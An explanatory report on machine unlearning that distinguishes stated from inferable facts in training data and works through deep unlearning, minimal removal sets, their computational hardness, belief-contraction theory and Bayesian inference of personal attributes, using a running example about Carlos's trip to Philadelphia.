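# Observable and latent information in training data, and why latent facts are hard to remove

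## What a dataset states and what can be worked out from it

A collection of text holds more information than its sentences state. Suppose one document in a language model's training data mentions that Carlos is going to a birthday party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another mentions that Susan lives in Philadelphia. No sentence in the data states that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, but anyone who reads both documents can infer it, and so, under some conditions, can a model trained on them. The party and Susan's home city are observable information because the data state them, while Carlos's location on Thursday is latent information because it has to be inferred.

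The distinction matters most in machine unlearning, which tries to remove chosen information from a trained model while keeping the rest. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) traces the field to the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law, under which people can ask a company to delete their personal data. People now also want to remove copyrighted books, artists' styles and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. An unlearning method usually starts from a list of items to remove. Carlos's trip to Philadelphia is not on such a list because no item in the dataset states it.

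### Three definitions

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the Carlos example and the vocabulary. A large group of computer scientists and legal scholars wrote it, and a shorter version appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines three things that someone might want to remove from a model.

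*Observed information*, their term for observable information, is data the developer explicitly presents to the model during training. It can be a whole training example, such as a sentence giving Susan's phone number, a set of examples, such as every document that mentions Susan, or part of an example, such as the digits of her phone number.

*Latent information* is information that is not explicitly presented to a model in training, but that someone can derive or otherwise elicit from the trained model because of the patterns it has learned. Carlos's presence in Philadelphia is one of the simplest examples. One latent fact can also lead to another. If the data also include the fact that Carlos lives alone in Boston, then his flat is probably empty on Thursday evening, which is more useful for a burglar to know than the party itself.

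*Higher-order concepts* are combinations of observed and latent information that appear in a model as coherent abstractions, knowledge or skills. Examples include "person", Marie Curie, Spiderman, basketball, justice, Cubism, gravity and mathematical reasoning.

Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that this last category is somewhat arbitrary. Latent information ranges from one-step deductions to what people call capabilities, and they decline to say how complex a piece of it must be to count as a concept. They keep the term because researchers claim to make models unlearn concepts, and it helps to have a name for what those researchers are trying to remove.

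The line between stated and unstated information is mostly clear, but some texts fall between the two. Liu's example is the fact that Joe Biden is the US president (true when Liu wrote), which appears repeatedly on the web in news articles, books, casual messages and Liu's own post. Some of those texts state it outright, but a report of Biden signing bills in the Oval Office implies it without quite stating it.

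The term "observable information" comes from Gray and Smith (2025), in *Technologist Roundtable*, a summary of a meeting that the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, held for academic experts and data protection regulators in July 2025. Cooper was one of the experts, so the summary derives from the earlier account and is not independent support for it. In its example, the data state that Lucy will visit John at home on Saturday, and that his house is in Washington, DC. The latent information is that Lucy will be in Washington on Saturday. Gray and Smith use only two categories, and they class "truth" and "personhood" as latent information, where Bogen and colleagues would call them higher-order concepts.

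Gray and Smith's data give the location of John's house, but the Carlos data give only the city where Susan lives. The reader has to assume that her house is in that city. Hardly anyone would notice making this assumption, but the conclusion depends on it as well as on the data.

### Two meanings of "latent"

Gray and Smith define latent information as what someone can deduce by combining pieces of observable information. Bogen and colleagues define it as what someone can derive or elicit from a trained model. The example of Carlos and Lucy fits both definitions, which makes the difference easy to miss.

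Whether a fact is deducible depends on the dataset and the allowed rules of inference. In principle, a person could work this out by hand, without a model. Testing whether a fact can be elicited requires a trained model, and two models trained on the same data may give different results.

A fact can follow from the training data without the model being able to produce it on demand. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this with 693 invented trios, each made up of two spouses and the city where the second was born. In one trio, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. For 450 trios, the training data contained both the separate facts and the combined question (in which city was the first person's spouse born?) with its answer, so that a model could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, it contained only the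 separate facts, each paraphrased many times and kept in separate documents. The researchers then asked four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, the combined question about those 243 trios.

All four models recalled the separate facts well. They also did well on the combined question when they could write out their steps, but scored at chance when they had to answer immediately. The two models that could be examined more closely gave the correct city about the same probability as a random city from the other answers.

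On the deduction reading, Hay's birthplace, as an answer to a question about Russ, is plainly latent information in such a model. On the elicitation reading, it depends on how one asks, and a test that demands a one-word answer would miss it. The failure also depends on where the model got the facts. Balesni and colleagues found that models could answer immediately when both facts had appeared in the same training document or in the same prompt, and often could when one of the facts was a real one from the model's original training.

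Newer models do better with real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, again allowing no written reasoning. GPT-4, released in 2023, got 9.7% of the two-step questions right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions right when a meaningless run of counting followed the question, and 46% and 18% without it. Greenblatt built the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score under 5%.

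These figures suggest that a developer can't count on a model failing to combine what it has learned. They don't overturn the experiment with Russ and Hay, since invented facts added late in training seem to behave differently from facts present throughout training. Size also matters. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models trained from scratch barely began to combine two facts in this way at eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens, or word fragments, of text. That is small by current standards, and the paper leaves open the possibility that larger models would do well.

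Greenblatt and Balesni et al. use "latent" in yet another sense, to describe reasoning that a model does without writing it down. In this report, a latent fact is one that the data do not state, and a model can reach it by reasoning written out in full.

Conversely, a model can express something that no reader could have deduced from its training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who instructed one model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model sometimes showed the same obsession, naming the cat as its favourite animal and making cat puns, although the numbers never mention cats.

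The extent of this effect is disputed. The paper's title attributes it to LoRA, which adapts a model with less computation by training a small add-on instead of the whole network. A fondness for cats may also seem to be a trait rather than a fact. Even so, the data passed something from one model to another, though a human reader would have found nothing in it to delete.

Whether a fact is latent in a dataset depends on who or what draws the inference, so naming this reasoner clears up much of the confusion. The reasoner may be a person, a system of formal rules, the trained model itself, or a stronger model working from the same data.

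An inferred fact may also be false. Bogen and colleagues point out that Carlos may attend the party by video call, in which case every sentence in the data is accurate but the conclusion is wrong, because it relied on the unwritten assumption that people go to parties in person. They also argue that if a model wrongly infers that someone has an illness, the output may still violate that person's privacy. Saying that the claim was mistaken, or that no training document contained it, would be a poor answer to that person's complaint.

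### What an unlearning method does

A language model consists of a fixed procedure for predicting text and a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that the procedure uses. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps so that the predictions fit the training data better. After training, the model uses only its parameters and no longer needs the training data.

That is why information is harder to delete from a model than from a database. An engineer can delete Susan's address from a database by finding its row and erasing it. In a model, each document shifts many parameters slightly and many documents shift the same parameter, so nobody can tell from the result which parameters hold the address. The experts at the Future of Privacy Forum's meeting described the information in a model as "tangled up", so that trying to remove dangerous knowledge about bioweapons may weaken the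 model's answers on science in general, or even its essay writing.

A training dataset is something like a database, in that an engineer can search it and delete documents from it. Deleting a document does not change a model that has already trained on it.

The obvious remedy is to delete the documents and train again. Let $D$ be the dataset and $A(D)$ the model that a training procedure $A$ produces from it. The documents to be forgotten form the *forget set* $S$, and the rest, $D \setminus S$, form the *retain set*. *Retraining from scratch* produces $A(D \setminus S)$, a model trained without $S$. Researchers often call this the gold standard of unlearning, though Bogen and colleagues pointedly keep the phrase in quotation marks.

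Retraining a large model is also very expensive, so most methods start from the existing model and try to change it into something close to the retrained one. Closeness is defined statistically because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the documents, and two runs on the same data give slightly different parameters. The definition therefore compares the range of models that unlearning might produce with the range that retraining might produce.

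Retraining removes the influence of the forget set, which is less than it sounds. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use a measure that makes this exact. The memorization score of a training example, with input $x_i$ and correct answer $y_i$, is

$$\Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

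or the chance that a model $f$ gets the example right after training with it, minus the chance that it does so after training without it. Take a photograph of a cat that somebody has labelled "chair". A model will give that label only if it trained on that very photograph, so the score is high, and leaving the photograph out changes the answer. An ordinary cat photograph labelled "cat" scores near zero, because the other cat photographs teach the same lesson.

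Inferable facts are like the ordinary cat example. Suppose the data did include a sentence placing Carlos in Philadelphia on Thursday. A model able to work that out from the party and Susan's home city would still answer correctly if the sentence were removed.

Everything so far concerns *removal*, which means eliminating the influence of chosen training data on the model's parameters. *Suppression* means making chosen content less likely to appear in outputs, whether or not the model still holds it. A developer can suppress content by training the model further to avoid it, or by leaving the model unchanged and adding a filter that checks user inputs and model outputs. According to Gray and Smith's summary, most developers used filters in mid-2025, while removal was still mainly a research topic.

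Writers disagree about how to classify methods that adjust a trained model's parameters without retraining it. Gray and Smith describe them as approximate ways of removing information. Bogen and colleagues count most such methods for generative models as suppression, because they don't guarantee that the information is gone.

The caution seems justified. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. They could reduce accuracy on the forgotten material to almost zero by adjusting the last stage of the network, which turns the internal representation of an input into a predicted category, and leaving the earlier stages unchanged. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a similar gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists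 recovery.

A filter that suppresses information has to recognise what it blocks, so its operator may need to keep the information that users are not supposed to see, as Bogen and colleagues note. If the information is a latent fact, such as that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, somebody may have to write it down for the first time in order to block it.

Triantafillou and colleagues think that "unlearning" has been used for two separate tasks. They propose *untraining* for undoing the influence of the examples listed in the forget set, and reserve *unlearning* for removing the concept or behaviour those examples represent. On their definition, an unlearned model should match $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, where $S^{\text{full}}$ contains every example in the data that captures the unwanted concept or behaviour, listed or not. As evidence that the distinction matters in practice,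 they cite work by Goel and colleagues on corrupted training data, in which methods that performed adequately when the forget set held all the corrupted items failed badly when it held only some of them. They also concede that in practice we may not know what $S^{\text{full}}$ contains.

With a latent fact the problem starts earlier, because a forget set can list only what the dataset states. Suppose Carlos asks a company to make its model forget that he will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. An engineer searches the training data for that statement and finds nothing. The forget set is empty, so $D \setminus S$ is $D$, and a full retraining run would produce the same kind of model again. The engineer has to list a fact Carlos did not complain about, either the party or the city where Susan lives. Liu describes this as a question of entailment, meaning what else a request to forget one thing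 covers, and asks whether unlearning Joe Biden should include the colour of Biden's cat. In Carlos's case deleting either fact would break the inference, so each is by itself a minimal removal set, a set of deletions that is sufficient and includes nothing unnecessary. But the model would lose either the birthday party or Susan's home city, and Carlos's request gives no basis for choosing between them.

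## Why deleting a fact means deleting the facts that imply it

If the data contained only these two facts, an engineer could hide Carlos's whereabouts by deleting either one. But training data usually offer more than one way to reach the same conclusion. A colleague may have mentioned Carlos's train ticket, or an invitation may give Susan's street address, and then deleting any one fact may not hide where he is. Logic is enough to work out which groups of deletions would succeed, but not to choose between them. Philosophers who study how people change their beliefs found this problem well before anyone tried to make a language model forget something.

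The clearest case is strict deduction, in which a conclusion either follows from the facts or doesn't. The case is less clear when the facts only make a conclusion probable.

### Facts, rules and closure

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied how to unlearn facts about families when those facts can be deduced from others. They write a fact as a triple $(o_1, r, o_2)$, where $r$ is the relation between objects $o_1$ and $o_2$. For example, (Camila Flores, *child*, Wyatt Ross) means that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. A knowledge base $K$ is a set of such triples.

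A rule has the form $B_1 \wedge \dots \wedge B_n \to A$. Whenever the knowledge base contains facts that fit every pattern on the left, the fact on the right follows. One of their rules is

$$(X, \textit{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \textit{father}, Z) \to (X, \textit{child}, Y)$$

If Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, and Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, then by this rule Wyatt is Camila's child. A model that has forgotten only that Wyatt is Camila's child still holds the two facts about Xavier, and anyone who can get both out of it can work out the rest. (The rule is wrong about stepchildren. Inside the formal system it counts as certain anyway.)

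The *deductive closure* of $K$ under the set of rules $R$ is the set we get by applying every rule to $K$, adding whatever comes out, and repeating until nothing new appears. Wu and colleagues write it as $\Omega(K, R)$. Formally, it is the smallest set that contains $K$ and to which the rules can add nothing. With a finite number of objects and relations, the process always ends because there are only finitely many triples to add.

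If we take "latent" to mean "deducible", the closure makes the distinction between observable and latent information exact. The observable facts are the members of $K$, and the latent facts are the members of $\Omega(K, R)$ that are not in $K$.

Suppose an unlearning method aims at a target fact $t$ and ends up removing a set of facts $U$. Wu and colleagues count $t$ as *deeply unlearned* with respect to the rules $R$ if

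$$t \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R)$$

In words, nobody can derive the target by applying the rules to what remains. If the method removes $t$ but the remaining facts still imply it, the unlearning is *superficial*. In the paper, $K$ is what the model knew before unlearning and $U$ is what it forgot, but the definition works equally well for a dataset and the statements an engineer deletes from it. The definition depends on the rules, so two people who accept different rules may disagree about whether the same deletion succeeded.

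### More than one route to Philadelphia

Suppose the training data contain four facts, each in a different document:

- *party*: Carlos will be at Susan's house on Thursday.
- *city*: Susan lives in Philadelphia.
- *street*: Susan's house is on Spruce Street in Philadelphia.
- *train*: Carlos arrives in Philadelphia by train on Thursday.

As before, the target is that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, and no document states it. Three everyday rules are enough to infer it: a guest at someone's house is in the city where the host lives, a person lives in the city where their house is, and a person who arrives in a city on a certain day is there that day.

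A *supporting set* is a group of facts that together imply the target, but would no longer do so if any one of them were removed. There are three here: {party, city}, {party, street} and {train}. {party, city, street} also implies the target, but it isn't a supporting set because it would still do so if you removed just the street or just the city.

To hide the target, an engineer has to delete at least one fact from every supporting set. If the deletions miss a set, that set is still in the data and still implies the target. Deleting a fact from every set is also enough, because if the target still followed from the remaining facts, some smallest group of them would imply it, and that group would be a supporting set the deletions had missed. The engineer therefore has to delete the train, which implies the target about Carlos by itself. The other two supporting sets both contain the party,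 so deleting it breaks both. An engineer who wants to keep the party has to delete both the city and the street.

That leaves two minimal removal sets, {party, train} and {city, street, train}. Putting back any one fact from either set makes the target derivable again. The larger set protects Carlos by deleting where Susan lives, although Susan didn't ask for this and may want people to be able to find her house. Deleting only the city was enough when the data held two facts, but it no longer works because the city can be derived from the street address.

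The number of minimal removal sets can grow exponentially with the number of supporting sets. Suppose a target has $n$ supporting sets with no facts in common, and each contains $k$ facts. A minimal removal set takes exactly one fact from each supporting set, so there are $k^n$ minimal removal sets. Each is minimal because restoring any deleted fact would complete its supporting set and make the target derivable again. With ten supporting sets of three facts each, there are 59,049 minimal removal sets, each containing ten facts.

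In practice, supporting sets overlap, so the numbers are usually smaller. Wu and colleagues built a test dataset of 100 fictitious people over four generations, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts such as jobs and birthplaces, and 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. For more than half of the target facts they tested, their search found between 6 and 17 minimal removal sets. Hiding a single relationship could require removing more than ten facts.

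### Finding a removal set

Their search works backwards from the target, which is the only fact on the deletion list at first. It looks up every combination of facts in the closure that yields the target by a single rule. For each combination, if none of those facts is on the list yet, the search picks one at random and adds it. It then repeats the process for each fact it added, because deleting a fact is pointless if other facts still imply it. Once the search has processed every fact on the list, it removes from the list any that $K$ never contained.

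In the Carlos example, two combinations each yield the target by a single rule: the party with the city, and the train alone. The search puts the train on the list and can pick either the party or the city from the other combination. If it picks the party, it stops there, because nothing else implies the party. If it picks the city, it must also add the street, which implies the city. In both cases, the search removes the target from the list at the end because no document stated it. The possible results are {party, train} and {city, street, train}, the same two sets as before.

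This procedure can also delete too much. If another rule derives the target directly from the party and the street, the search might select the city from one combination and the party from another, then add the street because it implies the city. That puts all four facts on the deletion list, which is more than necessary.

So Wu and colleagues prune the list. They go through it in random order and restore each fact that doesn't make the target derivable. The order determines which facts stay deleted. If the city in Susan's address comes up first, they can restore it and the street, but Carlos's party and the train have to stay deleted. If the party comes up first, they restore it and everything else stays deleted.

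One pass through the list guarantees a minimal removal set, because putting facts back can only add to the conclusions that can be derived, so a fact that cannot go back now cannot go back later. Their version still repeats the pass until nothing changes. To collect several minimal removal sets, they run the procedure many times with different random choices.

### Why the best removal set can be hard to find

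Finding a minimal removal set is quick, but finding the smallest one is NP-hard in general. An efficient method for finding the smallest set would also give efficient methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

Finding the smallest removal set is NP-hard. Any network of points joined by lines can represent a set of facts and rules, where each point is a fact and each line means that the two facts at its ends together imply the target. A removal set must then include at least one end of every line. Computer scientists call such a set of points a vertex cover, and finding the smallest one is a known NP-hard problem. A method that always found the smallest removal set quickly would therefore solve that problem quickly too.

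Finding the smallest removal set is hard when the supporting sets overlap, because deleting a shared fact breaks several of them at once and the best combination of shared facts may not be obvious. When the supporting sets have no facts in common, there are $k^n$ minimal removal sets, but this number doesn't make the problem hard, since they are all the same size and choosing one fact from each supporting set produces one.

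Wu and colleagues score an unlearning method by comparing the facts it removed with the minimal removal set it came closest to completing. They note that finding this set exactly can be NP-hard, so they use the closest one their random search found. The search may miss a closer set, which would make the method's score too low, but the score can't be too high.

Database researchers had studied nearly the same problem. In *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility*, Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2015) asked how few rows one has to delete from a database to change the answer to a yes-or-no query from yes to no, a number they call the query's resilience. They found that, for queries that combine tables without using any table twice, the problem is NP-complete if the query contains a certain pattern of three parts, called a triad, and can be solved efficiently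 if it doesn't. The smallest number of deletions that breaks an inference is therefore much easier to compute for some kinds of inference than for others, and one can tell which from the form of the query alone.

Freire and colleagues also allow for rows that nobody may delete. This leaves fewer options, but it can make an easy query hard as well as a hard query easy. In unlearning, some facts must stay as well. For example, no developer will remove the fact that Philadelphia is in Pennsylvania to protect one person's travel plans.

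The smallest deletion isn't always the least harmful. In one of Freire and colleagues' examples, deleting a single row removes the unwanted result but also removes another result, while deleting two other rows removes only the unwanted one. Database researchers treat minimising the number of rows deleted and minimising the number of other results lost as separate problems.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent unlearning method that uses another measure, the model's confidence in each fact. The method treats the facts in a model as a network, with people and things as points and facts as the lines between them. For example, Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the Harry Potter novels, are siblings. Even after this fact is removed, the model may still contain the fact that Arthur is the father of both, which gives a path from Ron through Arthur to Ginny. The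 method looks for all such paths, then removes the set of facts that cuts every path and has the lowest total confidence.

This approach avoids the NP-hard problem by treating every supporting set as a path, which reduces the task to finding a minimum cut in a network. Computer scientists have had fast methods for doing that for decades. However, merging the paths the method has found into one network can create new paths that don't support the target, and the cut will break those too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the cut also can't break a path that the search missed.

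The method uses the model's confidence in a fact as the penalty for deleting it, so it tends to keep high-confidence facts. This seems a reasonable way to spare general knowledge, since confidence tends to be higher for facts that many documents repeat. But if Susan's address appears in only one document and Carlos's visit in twenty, deleting the address will probably carry the lower penalty, regardless of who made the request.

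### Contraction

Philosophers and logicians approached the problem by asking what a reasonable person should do when giving up a belief. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, begins with a database of four statements: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. A program can infer that the bird is white. If the bird turns out to be black, at least one of the four statements must be removed, but "logical considerations alone do not tell you which beliefs to give up".

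The case closest to unlearning is what the field calls *contraction*, in which someone gives up a conclusion without learning anything new to replace it. In Gärdenfors's example, a person believes $\varphi$, $\psi$ and the conditional "if $\varphi$ and $\psi$, then $\chi$", and wants to stop believing $\chi$. They have to give up at least one of the other three beliefs. They could give up the conditional, whereas Wu and colleagues keep the rules fixed and delete only facts. That is probably the right choice for language models, because a model that lost the rule that guests are in the same city as their host would get many other things wrong.

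The standard theory of contraction, known as AGM, comes from Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's *On the logic of theory change* (1985). AGM represents a person's beliefs as a *belief set*, which is closed, meaning that it contains everything that follows from its members. Other theorists prefer a *belief base*, which contains only the beliefs that a person holds independently, not those that merely follow from them.

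A training dataset is more like a belief base, since an engineer can delete only what someone wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. Their beliefs have the same implications, so their closed belief sets are identical. When both learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to. Two datasets with the same implications can likewise need different deletions.

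A closed belief set also offers choices that a list of triples doesn't. Gärdenfors points out that anyone who gives up a belief must also decide which of its consequences to keep. Someone who no longer believes that all European swans are white might still believe that all of them except the one in the trap are white. In Carlos's case, an engineer could delete Susan's city and street but keep the weaker fact that Susan lives in Pennsylvania. The deleted facts imply this weaker fact, but it doesn't place Carlos in Philadelphia. If the data never state it, the engineer would have to add it.

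AGM has six basic conditions on contraction, and two of them correspond closely to unlearning. The *success* condition is that the proposition given up must not follow from what remains, unless it is a logical truth. This is Wu and colleagues' definition of deep unlearning in different notation. The *vacuity* condition is that if the proposition didn't follow from the original beliefs, nothing should change. An engineer who deletes nothing because no document places Carlos in Philadelphia is misapplying vacuity, because the condition covers everything that follows from the data, including facts that no document states.

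To contract a set of beliefs, Alchourrón and colleagues look at its largest subsets that don't imply the unwanted proposition. The four Carlos facts have two such subsets, {city, street} and {party}, which are the facts left after deleting one or the other minimal removal set. A person can keep one subset, or select several and keep only the beliefs they share. The second option is cautious, but {city, street} and {party} share no facts, so an engineer who didn't choose between them would have to delete all four.

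In *Kernel contraction* (1994), Hansson started from the facts that imply the one to be removed. A *kernel*, the same thing as a supporting set, is a minimal set of beliefs that implies the unwanted proposition. An *incision function* selects at least one belief from every kernel, and the contraction removes the selected beliefs. Wu and colleagues' search does the same, using random choices and a pruning step.

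Hansson showed that every AGM contraction of this kind is also a kernel contraction, but that the reverse is not true. In the Carlos example, deleting the party, the city and the train removes at least one fact from every kernel and leaves only the street. No AGM contraction of these facts produces this result, because the street alone is neither one of the two largest safe subsets nor their intersection. Deleting the city was also unnecessary, since the party had already been deleted. Removing a fact from every kernel makes the target underivable, but it can also remove more facts than necessary, so a minimal removal set must meet a further condition.

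### The dispute about recovery

The most disputed of the AGM conditions is *recovery*. If $K \div p$ is the result of giving up $p$, and $+$ means adding a belief along with its consequences, then recovery requires

$$K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$$

Under this condition, someone who gives up a belief and then takes it back should end up with everything they believed at the start. The condition is meant to keep people from giving up more than they have to. It seems right for someone who stops believing that there is a dollar in their pocket and then finds the dollar.

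In other cases recovery gives strange results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. The reader later learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child. By recovery, the reader must now believe in both the son and the daughter again, although the only evidence for either was the novel. In another example, a person once believed that George was a mass murderer and later gave up the belief that he was a criminal. Under recovery, if that person comes to believe that George is a shoplifter, they must also believe again that he is a mass murderer.

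For unlearning, recovery would be a fault. Suppose someone removes the fact that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday from a closed belief set, using a contraction that satisfies recovery. By ordinary logic, the remaining set must include the statement "if Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, then he will be at Susan's house". A neighbour who sees Carlos board the Philadelphia train could use that statement to find out about the party.

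Recovery doesn't hold in general for belief bases. If an engineer deletes the facts about the party and the train from the set of four, and somebody later adds that Carlos will be in Philadelphia, the fact about the party doesn't return, because no document ever contained the conditional linking the two. This is somewhat reassuring for a dataset, but less so for a trained model, which may have learned to associate Carlos's trips to Philadelphia with Susan even though no document explicitly stated the connection.

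Getting rid of recovery for closed belief sets has proved difficult. One of the more plausible attempts, *severe withdrawal*, has the side effect that, of any two beliefs that are not logical truths, at least one can't be given up without also giving up the other. Suppose a scholar believes that the car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under severe withdrawal, either dropping the belief about the car means dropping the one about Shakespeare, or dropping the one about Shakespeare means dropping the one about the car. The encyclopedia describes the search for something better as still open.

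### Choosing among the cuts

Since logic doesn't settle which beliefs to give up, Gärdenfors and others added a ranking. Some beliefs are more *entrenched* than others, meaning more useful in inquiry and deliberation, and a person should give up the least entrenched first. A law of nature explains far more than a single observation does, so a person should usually keep the law when one of the two must be given up.

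In Carlos's case, entrenchment would favour keeping Susan's address, because the address helps to locate everyone who visits her, whereas the party is a single event. Counting deletions gives the same answer in the four-fact example, since {party, train} is smaller than {city, street, train}. Deleting the party and the train is also fairer, because they are facts about the person who made the request.

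The agreement is a coincidence. Suppose Carlos wants the model to forget that he spends time in Philadelphia at all, and the data record five visits to Susan's house as well as the train journey. One minimal removal set now contains six facts (the five visits and the train), and the other contains three (the city, the street and the train). An engineer who wants the fewest deletions will erase Susan's address, while one who goes by entrenchment will probably keep it and delete the visits.

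A developer could try to make deletion fairer by declaring facts about other people undeletable, much as Freire and colleagues do with protected rows. In the four-fact example, this leaves {party, train} as the only removal set. But the party is also a fact about Susan. If the developer protects it too, every fact in the supporting set {party, city} is undeletable. Then no removal set exists, and the developer has to refuse Carlos's request or break the rule.

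Philosophy also has no settled theory of which beliefs to give up. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) review the work on belief revision for researchers who edit facts in language models. They report that many people have proposed standards, but none is generally accepted.

Model editing usually changes a model's answer to a prompt from one output to another, for example so that it places the Space Needle in London. An engineer could try to hide Carlos's trip this way, by training the model to deny that he will be in Philadelphia. But Hase and colleagues point out that statements of the form "it is not the case that X" leave open a great many possibilities. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be several possible addresses and little reason to prefer any of them. Similarly, a model that denies Carlos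 will be in Philadelphia has to place him somewhere else or contradict the facts it retains about the party. Contraction avoids this because it leaves the model with neither the claim that he will be there nor its denial.

Hase and colleagues also tested how far an edit spreads. They trained a language model from scratch on sentences generated from Wikidata, an online database of facts, and fitted a statistical model to the same data to calculate exactly how probable each related fact should be after an edit. The edits didn't carry over properly, and the language model's probabilities for related facts consistently differed from the correct ones. One would expect superficial unlearning to fail in the same way.

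They also question something more basic, whether a language model has a single set of beliefs. It may instead produce the beliefs of different characters in different contexts, or passively store what people put into it. The theory of contraction describes what should be left after a removal, but not how to change a network's parameters to get there.

### Reasoners who miss consequences

A closed belief set contains every consequence of what a person believes, and no one has ever worked out all of them. Philosophers call this idealization *logical omniscience*. Isaac Levi, whose work in the 1970s shaped the field, defended it by treating a belief set as what someone is committed to believing, whether or not they actually do. In 1984 the computer scientist Hector Levesque similarly distinguished *explicit* beliefs, which a person holds, from *implicit* beliefs, which are whatever follows from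 them, and applied logical omniscience only to the implicit ones.

The closure $\Omega(K, R)$ describes implicit belief, so it can include conclusions that a given reasoner would never reach. The models in Balesni and colleagues' test, for example, missed such conclusions when they had to answer immediately. A developer who insists on deep unlearning may therefore delete facts to prevent an inference that the model wouldn't have made. This is the safer mistake, since the model may be able to write out its steps, and a person or a stronger model can always combine the facts outside the model. But each unnecessary deletion still removes a fact that the developer could have kept.

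In more expressive logics, contraction can be difficult even for an ideal reasoner. *Effective AGM Belief Contraction* (2024) shows that every "non-finitary" logic, roughly one that can express infinitely many different statements, has AGM contractions that no computer program can carry out. The paper also shows how to construct computable contractions for a widely used logic of time. Wu and colleagues' triples avoid this problem because, with finitely many facts and fixed rules, a computer can always find the closure, if sometimes slowly.

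The opposite mistake is to use too few rules. Every rule in Wu and colleagues' system has the form "if these facts hold, so does this one", but people also reason in other ways. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) introduces a test that covers six types of inference. These include *modus ponens*, which infers "q" from "if p then q" and "p", as in the Carlos example, and *modus tollens*, which infers "not p" from "if p then q" and "not q". Another type covers paraphrases and aliases, which can preserve a fact after someone has removed every direct statement of it.

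The remaining data could still imply where Carlos will be, by modus tollens, even after an engineer has deleted the facts about the party, the city, the street and the train. Suppose one message reads "If Carlos isn't in Philadelphia on Thursday, I'm cancelling the restaurant", and a later one reads "I'm not cancelling the restaurant". Together they imply that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, though neither message states it. Rules like Wu and colleagues' can't express "not", so a search that used only such rules would leave both messages in the data.

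## Inferring personal facts from clues and from other people's records

The two messages about the restaurant strictly imply that Carlos will be in Philadelphia. Most of what a stranger could work out about him is less certain. His posts might suggest, without proving, that he is in his forties or has a particular illness. Deleting one of these weaker clues makes the conclusion less probable but rarely rules it out.

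### How clues add up

Suppose 2% of people have a certain chronic illness, and three documents each contain a clue about Carlos: he takes one morning off work every month, he has stopped drinking alcohol, and he orders from a particular pharmacy. Suppose also that the monthly morning off is five times as common among people with the illness as among people without it, giving up alcohol is four times as common, and using that pharmacy is three times as common. The numbers five, four and three are the clues' *likelihood ratios*.

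Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Before any clues, the odds that Carlos has the illness are 0.02 to 0.98, or 1 to 49. If the clues are independent, each one multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{1}{49} \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 = \frac{60}{49}$$

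Odds of 60 to 49 are a probability of 60/109, or about 55%. No document mentions the illness, and any one of the clues alone would leave the probability below 10%. An engineer who wants to hide the illness can delete some of the clues, with these results:

| Clues deleted | Probability that Carlos has the illness |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Pharmacy | 29% |
| Alcohol | 23% |
| Morning off | 20% |
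| Morning off and alcohol | 6% |
| All three | 2% |

Deleting the strongest clue leaves a probability of about 20%, which is ten times the base rate and might be enough to interest an insurer. Whether the engineer has removed the fact depends on what threshold somebody chooses. If the probability must fall below 25%, deleting either the morning off or the alcohol is enough. If it must fall below 10%, the engineer has to delete any two of the clues, and if it must fall below 5%, all three. No deletion from Carlos's documents can bring it under 2%, because that is the base rate in the population.

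The multiplication assumes that the clues are independent, both among people with the illness and among people without it. If Carlos takes the morning off to go to the pharmacy, the two clues give largely the same information. Multiplying both ratios would then make the probability too high, and deleting one clue would do little to prevent the inference.

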